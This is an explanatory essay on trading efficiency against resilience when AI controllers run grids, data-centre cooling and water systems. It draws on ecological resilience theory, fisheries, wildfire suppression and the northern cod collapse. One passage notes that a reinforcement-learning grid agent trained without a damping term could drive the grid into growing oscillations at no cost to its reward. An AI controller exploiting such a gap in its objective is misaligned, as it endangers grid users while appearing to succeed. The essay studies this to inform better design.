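# Resilience rather than efficiency as an objective for AI managing complex systems

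## Resilience, efficiency and what an AI controller optimises

Efficiency and resilience are two aims in managing a complex system such as a fishery, a water network or a power grid. Efficiency is the output or service obtained per unit of cost under normal conditions. Resilience is, loosely, the capacity to come through a disturbance, though ecologists and engineers define it differently. The two aims conflict wherever spare capacity costs money. AI controllers, which are learned systems that choose or recommend operating actions for a physical or economic system, now make some of these trade-offs.

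Suppose five identical transmission lines carry power from a cheap power station to a city. A grid controller can load each line to 98% of its limit, which saves fuel because the cheap station supplies more of the city's power. Or it can load each line to 80% and run a more expensive plant near the city to make up the difference. On an ordinary day, loading the lines to 98% is better. But if a storm takes out one line, its power shifts onto the other four. Lines loaded to 80% rise to 100% and keep working, but lines loaded to 98% rise to 122.5%, and unless someone cuts the flow quickly, protective equipment disconnects a second line and then a third. Engineers call this a cascade, a failure that overloads other parts and makes them fail in turn.

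Ecologists encountered a version of this problem long before AI was a concern for grid engineers. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, suggested that managing a fish population for maximum sustained yield (the largest catch that the stock can, in theory, replace each year) might paradoxically raise its chance of extinction. Some managed fisheries, forests and rangelands have since fit this pattern. Whether an AI system that runs infrastructure for efficiency creates the same danger depends on whether the ecological lesson transfers to engineered systems, whether anyone can measure resilience well enough to act on the result, and how much efficiency must be given up for resilience in years when nothing goes wrong.

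### Two meanings of resilience

In 1973 Holling distinguished stability from resilience, two properties that ecologists had tended to conflate. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with more stable systems returning faster and fluctuating less. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships among the system's parts. A system can be high in one and low in the other. His example was the spruce budworm, an insect whose outbreaks periodically kill much of the mature fir in the forests of eastern Canada. The populations fluctuate widely, so stability is low, but the community of insect, predators and trees persists.

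Holling (1996) gave the distinction new names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience covers what he had earlier called stability, and is usually measured by how fast a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different self-sustaining state.

He explained the difference with a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the system's present state, and the ball rolls towards the bottom of whichever valley it is in. Each valley is a regime, a self-sustaining way of behaving, such as a clear lake or a turbid one. A regime's basin of attraction is the set of positions from which the ball rolls back to the bottom of that valley. The ridge at the edge of the basin is the threshold. Once a push carries the ball over it, the ball settles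 in the next valley and stays there after the push has ended. Engineering resilience is how fast the ball rolls back, and ecological resilience is how large a push it takes to move the ball over the ridge. Someone who assumes that the landscape has only one valley can measure only engineering resilience, because there is no ridge to cross.

The landscape itself can change. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) illustrates this with a raft that has a weight on top and people moving about on it. The basin of attraction is the range of movements that do not tip the raft. As the weight grows, the range shrinks, and eventually the raft flips whatever the people do, possibly with little warning. The weight changes slowly and the people move quickly, so an observer who watches only the people will not notice the basin shrinking. If the weight is cargo, adding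 more makes the raft more efficient as transport while also shrinking the basin.

A system can therefore recover quickly and still be close to a threshold. Holling's clearest example is body temperature. Birds and mammals keep their internal temperature within a narrow range through five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat production. They quickly correct small departures from normal, so their engineering resilience is high, but Holling describes their normal temperature as "perilously close to lethal". In the figures he collected, the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive spans about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, which face the most variable conditions, about 30°C for cold-blooded aquatic animals, and about 20°C for birds and mammals.

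A comparison of three broad groups cannot establish that steady temperature caused the narrow span, and Holling stressed that birds and mammals flourish despite it. He credited the overlap among the five mechanisms, none of which is especially efficient alone. The example does show that speed of return is a poor guide to distance from the edge. Return speed depends on the shape of the valley near its bottom, away from the ridge that forms the edge. As Ludwig and colleagues pointed out, the linear mathematics behind the usual measure of return holds only very close to the equilibrium.

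Robustness is how well a system keeps performing during a disturbance. In the five-line example, the city that keeps its full supply through the storm has a robust grid, regardless of how quickly power would have returned after an outage. Research on AI for grids often needs both terms, and "resilience" there can be closer to Holling's engineering sense than to his ecological one. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines resilience as the ability to prepare for, adapt to and recover rapidly from unexpected changes. It measures resilience by how far and for how long an AI agent's performance falls, without reference to a second regime.

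### How designers specify an AI controller

Many AI controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical score for the results. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that Meta built for data centre cooling. The state is the set of readings that describe the data centre at a given moment, which cover outside air, supplied air, the temperatures of the aisles between server racks, and the power that the servers draw. The action is an airflow setting, which determines how fast the fans run. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in this controller it is a neural network. The reward is the number that training maximises over time. Meta based it on energy and water savings, on the condition that temperatures stay within specification.

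The remaining part is the discount factor, written $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of the same reward now. If the controller acts every five minutes, 500 steps is less than two days.

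Spare margin does not appear in that sum, so it can affect the policy only through the rewards that the simulator produces when margin is present or absent. Suppose, using invented figures, that running the five lines at 98% rather than 80% saves £500 an hour, that one of the lines fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and that a cascade costs £10 million. The expected loss from running at 98% is then £1,000 an hour, twice the saving, and a controller that maximises reward should settle on 80%. If the simulator omits line failures, the expected loss falls to zero and running at 98% earns £500 more in every hour of training. Including the failures but counting only fuel in the reward has the same effect. Bad luck may also do this, since a training run of 5,000 simulated hours has roughly a 61% chance of containing no line failure.

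A designer can also put a price on margin directly. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, did so for a small simulated grid. As long as the calculation of power flows has a solution, their agent receives

$$R_t = r_{\text{surv}} - \lambda_0 n_{0,t} - \lambda_1 n_{1,t} + \lambda_\zeta \zeta_t - \text{costs}$$

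at each step. Here $r_{\text{surv}}$ is a fixed bonus for keeping the grid running, $n_0$ is the number of overloads at present, and $n_1$ is the number that would arise if single lines failed, tried one at a time. The term $\zeta$ (the damping ratio) measures how fast the grid's most persistent oscillation dies away. The costs are those of changing generators' output and voltage, with a penalty if the generator that balances the system leaves its limits. Each $\lambda$ is a weight that the designers chose.

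For comparison, they trained a second agent with $\lambda_\zeta$ set to zero and everything else unchanged. Negative damping, under which oscillations grow, did not end a training episode, so the second agent could steer the grid into this condition without losing any reward. If it did, the fault would lie entirely in the specification, because the agent would have optimised its objective correctly.

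The term $n_1$ is a version of the N-1 rule, the oldest formal protection of margin in grid operation. Under the rule, losing any single component must not cause further failures. The European wording, reproduced in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, requires the elements remaining in operation to accommodate the new situation "without violating operational security limits". If a failure leaves the grid short of that standard, the operator must restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid whose voltages and flows are all within limits still enters an "alert state" if its reserve capacity falls by more than 20% for longer than 30 minutes and the operator has no means of compensating.

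With $n$ identical parallel lines, the rule lets each carry at most $(n-1)/n$ of its limit, which is 80% for five lines and 50% for two. A controller that has to obey the rule cannot run the five lines at 98%, however much fuel that would save. But the rule only protects against the loss of one line. If the storm takes out two of the five together, the load on each of the remaining three rises from 80% to 133% of its limit.

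### Where AI already runs or advises on infrastructure

How much this matters in practice depends on how much authority operators have given AI. In closed-loop control, the system's output goes straight to the equipment. In other deployments, a person reads the output and decides what to do. A large body of research has been done only in simulation.

Closed-loop control is most established in data-centre cooling. Google began in 2016 with software that recommended settings to its staff and later let the AI control the cooling directly, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Meta's pilot started in 2021 and cut the energy use of the supply fans by 20% and water use by 4% on average, while keeping temperatures within specification. Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling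 Explained* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

Phaidra's (2026) cooling agent shows how optimising for efficiency can use up safety margin. Conventional controllers react only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes, so operators over-cool their buildings as a safety buffer, which Phaidra says wastes massive amounts of energy. Its agent responds to the servers' power draw instead, in under ten seconds, and reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% in tests on live systems. Because the temperature is steadier, the company proposes running the coolant warmer and using the saved power for computing. In Holling's terms, the agent raises engineering resilience, and the operator uses the gain to run closer to the limit. That may well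 be a good trade, since the chips slow themselves down before they overheat, but it leaves less margin if the agent fails or its power readings are wrong.

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, uses an AI tool called the Optimizer to balance supply and demand on the grid (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool forecasts how much balancing energy the system will need and activates it automatically, always taking the most economical offers. It went into operation between January and May 2025. Staff oversee the process and regularly check the results, but no longer approve each activation.

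Water utilities are at an earlier stage. The Canadian town of Drayton Valley worked with RL Core Technologies on a system that adjusts chemical dosing at its treatment plant throughout the day. The system could cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in cleaning filters by 15%, according to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*. In 2026 the company launched a product that also covers pumping and aeration. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that operators retain manual control of it.

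AI mostly advises on how to route power through a transmission grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions, at the Dutch operator TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The tool proposes changes to the connections inside substations, which reroute power without the operator having to pay power plants to change their output. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by the tool's developers Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, the first version searches through configurations and does not learn a policy. Its objectives include low line loading in normal operation and after a single failure, so margin is part of what it optimises.

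Relatively simple plans from the tool often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The first deployment covered nine substations, and the operator made the final choice the evening before. TenneT also gave its operators a fixed shortlist of plans, updated perhaps monthly, because a new set every day would have been too much to absorb.

Other grid operators are at a similar stage. NESO, the British system operator, found partly developed tools for rearranging grid connections in use at 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. Only a handful of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning, and in a related benchmarking exercise NESO found that the tools were not integrated with operators' control systems. Automation is used with similar caution in traffic management. Leyli-abadi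 and colleagues describe an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway, while in air traffic control, human controllers keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

Learned controllers with wide authority over a grid's lines and generators still exist largely in simulation. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a test grid of nine nodes. Tjhay and colleagues used Grid2Op, which simulates grid operation, and railway researchers train teams of agents to reroute trains in a comparable simulator called Flatland. The European project AI4REALNET, which funded both Tjhay's work and Leyli-abadi's, aims to go further. Its summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists three levels of automation for such networks: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full control by AI.

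## How fisheries, forests and rangelands lost resilience under steady-yield management

Managers of renewable resources have managed complex systems for much longer than AI controllers have. For much of the twentieth century, they tried to keep one output, such as the catch from a fishery or the number of cattle on a rangeland, high and steady. Many succeeded for years before the system broke down.

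In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) offer a general explanation that begins with an agency controlling a target variable, such as the number of insects in a forest. This reduces the system's natural variation, and patches of forest or grassland become more alike. Because the control works, industry invests on the assumption that it will keep working, while the agency cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently. Eventually the system collapses in a drought or an outbreak that it would once have absorbed.

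From this they drew a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation. They accepted that society benefits from controlling nature, and did not ask anyone to stop managing it. The rule is hard to apply because a manager may learn which variation was critical only after suppressing it.

### Separating the links

The account makes several claims that could be true or false independently. Cox (2016) separated them in *The Pathology of Command and Control*. He combined Holling and Meffe's article with James Scott's work on state planning and James Acheson's on failures of resource management, and diagrammed the result as 21 numbered links so that researchers could check each one against a case.

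Some of the links between steady-yield management and lost resilience are political, such as the weakness of local resource users against a central authority. Others concern the poor fit of a uniform policy to varied places. Holling and Meffe contributed most to the part of the explanation that begins with managers simplifying the system. Managers reduce it to a few measurable quantities, choose one output to maximise, and apply control to get it. The processes they leave out then decline, because nobody is looking after them and the control often works against them. As a result, the system loses resilience and degrades.

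Holling and Meffe differ from Scott on when the damage appears. For Holling and Meffe, it shows when a disturbance strikes, so a managed system can look healthy until then. Scott thought the system would deteriorate even without a disturbance, because control removes processes on which the output depends. A manager might therefore see Scott's kind of failure coming in the yield figures, but the kind Holling and Meffe describe would not show there until a disturbance struck.

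Cox also records a standing objection that managing for a single target can preserve the rest of the system if the target depends on it. Much of the US Endangered Species Act rests on this idea, as officials protect one species in the hope of keeping its whole habitat. A narrow objective is therefore not harmful in itself. It is most dangerous when the target keeps doing well for a long time while the things that support it decline.

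Once mills, fleets and jobs depend on the control, managers do not change course because more control is the easiest response to each new problem. Cox calls this lock-in and takes an example from Scott. German foresters who had planted single-species conifer forests found that birds, ants and spiders had disappeared. They put up nesting boxes, raised ant colonies for release and reintroduced spiders, but kept planting a single species. Cox doubts that handing resources to local communities or private firms would solve this, because both also choose quick technical fixes.

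### Cattle, budworm and salmon

Grazing shows the biological mechanism most clearly. Holling describes semiarid grasslands in eastern and southern Africa where wild herbivores grazed in short, intense bursts separated by periods of recovery. Two groups of grasses grew together there. One had deep roots and could survive both drought and heavy grazing. The other put its growth into leaves, which made it more productive and more attractive to grazers but vulnerable to drought. The leafy grasses gained an advantage between bursts of grazing, and the deep-rooted grasses regained it during each burst.

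Ranchers replaced these bursts of grazing with a moderate number of cattle all year round. Leafy grasses then always had the advantage, and the deep-rooted grasses declined, along with the soil and water they held. The land produced more in the short term, but when drought came, too little of the drought-resistant, deep-rooted grass was left, and the grassland could flip to woody shrubs. The timing of grazing matters more in this case than the average amount, so a rancher who tracked only the average would have missed the cause.

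Forest managers in eastern Canada tried to control one variable, the spruce budworm. Spraying in the 1950s and 1960s reduced foliage loss and delayed tree deaths, which protected the pulp industry and encouraged it to build more mills. It also left a moderate infestation across large areas of partly protected, increasingly uniform forest. Holling judged that this forest was vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before, and that preventing it would take ever more vigilance.

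The crisis he reports from New Brunswick took a different form. Spraying was becoming more expensive as oil prices rose and the public objected to pesticides, while past harvests and persistent low-level damage were reducing the supply of mature trees. Staff at the responsible agencies nevertheless believed that they were controlling the damage cheaply and that wood was plentiful. In the late 1970s an inventory showed that the forest could not supply the existing mills, as modellers had predicted. The province then passed a law that reorganised logging licences and forest management. The New Brunswick case therefore supports the theory's claims about dependence and complacency much better than its claim about sudden ecological collapse, and it shows that lock-in can end.

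Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America made catches larger and more predictable. Commercial and sport fishers responded by investing and fishing more, which drove many of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction. The steadier total catch hid the loss of these independent stocks, and the industry came to depend on a few hatchery-supported ones, whose productivity then began to fall as ocean conditions changed.

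Holling chose all three cases and presents them as histories, without comparing them to similar unmanaged systems. They establish that the mechanism is plausible and that something like it happened, but not how often steady-yield management leads to a loss of resilience.

### Maximum sustainable yield and the fixed quota

A simple model of a fishery shows how a policy can be optimal on paper and fragile in practice. Let $S$ be the size of the stock and $K$ the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. In the logistic model, the stock adds

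$$g(S) = rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each year, where $r$ is the growth rate when fish are scarce and food is plentiful. Growth is small when the stock is small, because there are few parents, and small again near $K$, because the fish compete for food. The slope of the curve is $r(1 - 2S/K)$, which is zero at $S = K/2$. Growth there is $rK/4$, and this is the maximum sustainable yield.

With $r = 0.4$ and $K = 1{,}000$, annual growth is highest at a stock of 500, where it reaches 100. A manager who wants the highest steady catch could set a quota of 100 a year. If the stock starts above 500, it grows by less than 100 a year, so the quota draws it down to 500 and holds it there.

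Suppose a bad year then cuts the stock to 450. Growth is now $0.4 \times 450 \times 0.55 = 99$, one short of the quota. The stock falls to 449, growth falls a little more, and the gap widens. The decline is very slow at first, with the stock still at about 438 after ten years, but after 40 years it is about 282. In the 48th year there are not enough fish left to fill the quota. Until then the fleet lands exactly 100 a year, so the decline does not show in the catch figures.

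Now suppose the manager takes 20% of the current stock. At 500 the catch is again 100. At 450 it is only 90, which is 9 less than growth, so the stock begins to recover. The two rules give the same catch at equilibrium, but under the fixed quota the equilibrium is exactly at the threshold. A smaller fixed quota puts the equilibrium above the threshold.

| Rule | Yearly catch at equilibrium | Stock at equilibrium | Stock below which collapse follows | Stock ten years after a fall to 450 |
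|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 438 |
| Fixed quota of 90 | 90 | 658 | 342 | 547 |
| 20% of the stock | 100 | 500 | none above zero | 494 |

Reducing the catch by a tenth lets the fishery withstand a sudden loss of up to 316, whereas under the full quota it could withstand none. The proportional rule does even better in this model, but the catch then varies from year to year, which a fleet with loans to repay may find hard to accept.

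The proportional rule also requires an estimate of the fish stock. If a survey shows twice the true stock, a manager who means to take 20% actually takes 40%. That harvest rate equals $r$, so the stock declines towards zero.

The fixed quota fails because the catch does not adjust to the state of the stock, which can happen without any loss of diversity or a landscape growing uniform. Managing for steady yield can therefore erode resilience in at least two separate ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, setting the catch as a share of the stock would not have helped preserve the drought-resistant grasses.

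### Putting out every fire

In 1935 US agencies adopted the "10 a.m. rule", which required crews to put out each new wildfire by ten o'clock the next morning. Small fires clear dead wood and undergrowth, so extinguishing them leaves more fuel for later fires. The policy did achieve its aim of putting fires out. According to Outdoor News' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly, reviving discredited policy* (2026), the four Interior Department agencies that supplied firefighters to the new US Wildland Fire Service have extinguished 98% of the fires they handled.

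Crews can put out weak fires but not the strongest, so the fires that still burn are disproportionately extreme. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. To measure it separately from the build-up of fuel, they simulated fires with the same ignitions, weather and vegetation under different levels of suppression, from none to the most that crews could achieve.

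Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity by the same amount as 102 years of projected climate change would. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression and 4% without suppression. The comparable figure in US records is 98%.

Fire suppression reduced the total area burned in the simulations. But as the climate grew drier, the burned area increased by 5.0% a year under maximum suppression, compared with 1.8% without suppression. Under suppression, the burned area started from a lower base but doubled every 14 years instead of every 39. A manager who judged the policy by the area burned so far would think it a success and would be poorly prepared for the later increase.

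Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy in the spirit of the Golden Rule, in which crews let weak fires spread and fought stronger ones harder. The share burning at high severity was on average 15–17% lower than with no suppression. The researchers concede that this policy is sometimes impractical or unsafe, and that it can be used less often as the climate dries and people build in fire-prone areas.

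Their model cannot show a forest crossing a threshold, because no fire in it affects the fuel available to a later one. Field evidence of such a crossing comes from the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, where tree rings contain scars from fires the trees survived. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scars from 110 sites in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*. Between 1508 and 1899, the median interval between large fires was three years and the longest was 12. After 1899 there was no large fire for 78 years.

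Since 1995, fires have killed most or all of the trees on about 61,000 of the area's 240,000 hectares. The fires destroyed 35 of the 110 sites, each of which had survived several earlier fires. When the researchers placed burned patches of modern size at random on the historical landscape, no arrangement left the scar record intact, so fires like these cannot have been normal in the past. Large areas have since become shrubland or grassland with no young conifers, partly because surviving trees are too far away to seed the middle of the biggest patches. If the recent rate continues, half of the modern dry-conifer forest will remain in 2055.

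Fire suppression was only part of the cause. Livestock ate the grass that used to carry low fires, settlers' expansion ended Indigenous burning, and the climate warmed. Forests now burn more severely than they used to, but the amount of fire is not new. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (2025) reports that fires in 2020, a record year by modern standards, reached 6% of fire-scar sites across the continent, which is the historical average, compared with 29% in 1748.

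Some researchers doubt that accumulated fuel explains the change. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* found no relationship in sequoia groves between the years since the last fire and the share that burned at high severity. It also argues that most earlier research agrees, and that hot, dry and windy weather largely determines how a fire behaves. If so, the case for blaming fuel buildup in long-unburned forest is weaker than commonly assumed. The suppression bias would still apply, because it operates even when the amount of fuel stays the same.

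In April 2026, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered a return to full fire suppression, arguing that small fires could explode in that year's conditions. The Forest Service followed the same approach. *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn* (Richards, 2026) reports that the Wildland Fire Service's chief, Brian Fennessy, answered critics by asking where in the West they would want to put fire on the ground. That was a reasonable question in a summer with little snowmelt and extreme heat. But suppression will also look right in the next dry year, when there may be more fuel, so the decision to let mild fires burn keeps being put off, an example of Cox's lock-in.

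Managers can also reduce fuel by lighting fires deliberately in mild weather. OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* (2026) reports that the Forest Service burned about half as much land this way in 2025 as in either of the two previous years. But in an April 2026 memorandum, the Department of Agriculture told the service to work on removing barriers to such burning, according to USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026).

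### Northern cod, from closure to a 59,000-tonne quota

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is the most famous case of a managed fishery that collapsed. European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about three times the yearly average of the 1950s. By 1978 it had fallen to 138,500 tonnes. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in the late 1970s, and the stock partly recovered during the 1980s but crashed in the early 1990s. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. According to The Conversation, the cod population fell by 99% from its historical size.

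Limited inshore fishing continued in most years. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which the government raised to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 tonnes in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) equates the latest quota to a total harvest rate of 12% and notes that the stock is in the healthy zone for the first time since the closure.

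The scientific basis is Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The department estimates that 542,000 tonnes of cod are old enough to spawn and gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the healthy zone. It classes a stock as healthy above 80% of the size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, and as critical below 40% of that size. Fisheries managers once used maximum sustainable yield to set a target for the catch, and they now also use it to set a warning level for the stock.

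Critics object partly to where the department puts that line. Until 2023 it set the edge of the critical zone at a level based on the 1980s. It then changed its method, which lowered the line and moved the cod from "critical" to "cautious", although the amount of fish was the same. The department acknowledges that further downward revisions have improved the stock's status by more than the growth in fish alone would justify.

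When the quota doubled in 2025, Rebecca Schijns of the conservation group Oceana Canada called the increase a political choice made under pressure. Carey Bonnell, of the fishing company Ocean Choice International, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the stock could sustain a moderate fishery and that yearly assessments would let managers change course.

The 2026 increase reopened the argument. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had advised holding all removals at 42,867 tonnes, citing uncertainty in the assessment model and a recreational catch that nobody measures fully. The department projects that if removals stay at 42,867 tonnes, the stock has a 68% chance of being healthy in 2029 and a 36% chance of being smaller than in 2026. At 64,301 tonnes, the scenario closest to the government's decision, those chances are 60% and 44%. The risk of falling into the critical zone rises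 only from 3% to 5%, so most of the disagreement is about how much stock growth to give up and how far to trust the model.

The model's estimates warrant caution. In 2025 the department estimated the biomass at the start of that year at about 524,000 tonnes. In 2026, after dropping recent tagging data that conflicted with its surveys and catch records, it estimated the spawning stock at the same date at 449,000 tonnes. A gap of that size would not endanger a stock harvested at 12%, but it would matter a good deal if the fleet were fishing near the maximum.

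### Did yield optimisation destroy the cod?

The history of cod only partly illustrates the dangers of maximum sustainable yield, though people often cite it as an example. The peak catches of the 1960s came from a fishery that was practically open to all, in which no one was optimising for the long run. In some years before the collapse, fleets took more than half of the cod biomass, far above any plausible sustainable maximum. In the worked example above, a manager aiming at the maximum takes 20%.

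Errors in assessment made this possible. Jake Rice, who later became the fisheries department's chief scientist, recalls that the first warnings appeared in 1985 and 1986, when the offshore fleet was doing extremely well but inshore fishers were having some of their worst summers in a generation. Scientists could not explain the difference. In the late 1980s the quota was about 240,000 tonnes. By 1990 scientists were more certain of the decline but still arguing over its cause, and they suspected foreign fleets, seals and unreported catches.

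The water then became extremely cold, and in 1991 the stock of capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the natural mortality rate of adult cod rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 between 1992 and 1994. Without fishing, about 67% of the fish survive a year at a rate of 0.4, and about 8% survive at a rate of 2.5. No harvest rule could have kept the cod stock steady through such high mortality, but more fish would have survived if decades of heavy fishing had not already depleted the stock.

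The cod case has the narrow focus on catch, the dependence of fleets and towns, and the shock that Cox includes among the links. It lacks the link that Holling and Meffe treat as central, because there is little sign that managers had reduced the stock's natural variation. The slow recovery is not enough to establish whether the cod had entered a different regime. They stayed scarce for many years under light fishing, as expected after a regime shift, but capelin, which cod eat, stayed scarce too, and a lack of food would have had the same effect.

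Many fisheries scientists draw a more optimistic lesson, that well-managed stocks recover. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington and colleagues compiled data on the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. They found that on average these stocks were growing and had reached the levels that managers aim for. Regions with less developed management had about three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. Northern cod now fits this pattern of recovery. Its fishing mortality has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, and its spawning stock has nearly doubled since 2022.

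This is strong evidence against the view that managing for yield ends in collapse. It is weaker evidence about resilience, because average abundance does not show how large a shock each stock could take, and the stocks that governments assess tend to be the ones they manage well. Successful managers also depart from the fixed quota in the example by reassessing the stock often, cutting the catch when the stock shrinks and treating certain stock sizes as limits. Canada has yet to define a maximum removal rate for northern cod, so the minister decides each year how closely the quota follows the stock.

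Whether the limits should have been lowered is still disputed. The spawning stock once reached at least 1.1 million tonnes and is still less than half that size. Rice believes that no management strategy could make it much larger under present ocean conditions. If so, the old targets were out of reach and lowering them was right. But if decades of overfishing helped cause the poorer conditions, the lower limits allow a stock to be classed as healthy while it is still partly damaged by overfishing.

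## Why smoothing out variation can bring collapse closer

The fixed quota in the fishery example failed because the catch did not respond to the stock, and steady grazing hurt the African grasslands by changing which grasses grew. Smoothing can also do harm by turning short fluctuations into long ones. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (2015), Carpenter, Brock and colleagues simulated a lake, a fish stock and a savanna, each of which shifts to a worse regime past a threshold. In all three, a manager who reduced variation over a few years brought the collapse closer.

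The safe operating space is the range of conditions in which crossing a known threshold is unlikely. In the simulations, the edges of this space moved inwards when a manager evened out the fluctuations inside it, although he might have assumed they would stay where they were.

### A lake, a fish stock and a savanna

The lake is modelled on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds algae and builds up in the sediment. Without random shocks, the simulated water stays clear as long as the lake receives less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, and this range is the safe operating space. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between sediment and water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a stable, turbid state.

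The manager ran a point source of pollution, such as a sewage plant, and made small, brief changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. These changes reduced fluctuations in water quality with periods shorter than about six years but increased slower ones. The lake then left its clear-water state at a lower nutrient load than it did without smoothing.

Carpenter and colleagues tried two kinds of manager for the fish stock. The first offset environmental shocks directly and left fishing alone, while the second adjusted the catch each year to keep it steady. Slow fluctuations grew under both, and the stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate. Steadying the catch also raised the average catch slightly, so only the first approach isolates the effect of smoothing. It is less realistic, though, because in many ecosystems nobody can offset the weather.

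On the savanna, the manager smooths the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants. Without smoothing, grass declined gradually as the number of cattle rose, but with smoothing it collapsed to nothing at a lower number of cattle, and woody plants took over. When the manager instead damped the slow fluctuations and let the year-to-year ones grow, grass stayed plentiful at every number of cattle tested. The outcome depended on which fluctuations the manager suppressed, a distinction that a blanket rule to allow more variation would ignore.

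Slow fluctuations are dangerous because bad conditions last longer. *Climate reddening promotes the chance of critical transitions* (Van der Bolt, 2020) illustrates this with a fishery model in which the healthy stock disappears at a harvest rate of about 2.6. When Van der Bolt raised the rate from 2.2 to 2.7 for 30 time steps and then lowered it again, the stock had already fallen too far to recover. A short enough increase would have done no lasting harm. She also ran five ecosystem models with random fluctuations of equal variance but different speeds, and slower fluctuations made tipping more likely in all five. Some runs also tipped much later than others, because good conditions last longer too.

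The effect of slower fluctuations depends on the species. *Timescale analyses of fluctuations in coexisting populations* (Desharnais, Muchlinski and colleagues, 2022) reviews theoretical work in which slow fluctuations endanger populations that return to equilibrium gradually, while fast ones endanger populations that overshoot it. It also cites an analysis of 554 animal populations, in which those with slower fluctuations took less time to decline by 90%. Laboratory results are mixed. *Temporal autocorrelation in host density increases establishment success of parasitoids* reports that slower variation helped a population persist, whereas earlier experiments had found harm. None of these studies involved a manager smoothing out variation, so the evidence for the full sequence from smoothing to collapse comes from simulation.

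### Bode's integral

Carpenter and colleagues compare their result to a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode derived for feedback loops. A feedback loop measures a system's output and uses the measurement to adjust it, as a thermostat does. The loop is linear if doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Its sensitivity at a given frequency, written $|S(\omega)|$, is the size of the output's fluctuation with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the controller halves disturbances at that frequency, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles them. For a linear loop that is stable without control,

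$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency and $\ln$ the natural logarithm. The logarithm is negative where the controller damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so the controller must add 2.3 at other frequencies. If it can spread this over only one more unit, it amplifies disturbances there tenfold. Over two units the average amplification is 3.2-fold, and over ten units it is 1.26-fold.

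Stein (2003) argues in *Respect the Unstable* that the amplification can't be spread so thinly that nobody notices it. Doing so would require the equipment to respond precisely over a very wide range of frequencies, and real sensors, motors and computers stop responding precisely beyond some limit. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of it.

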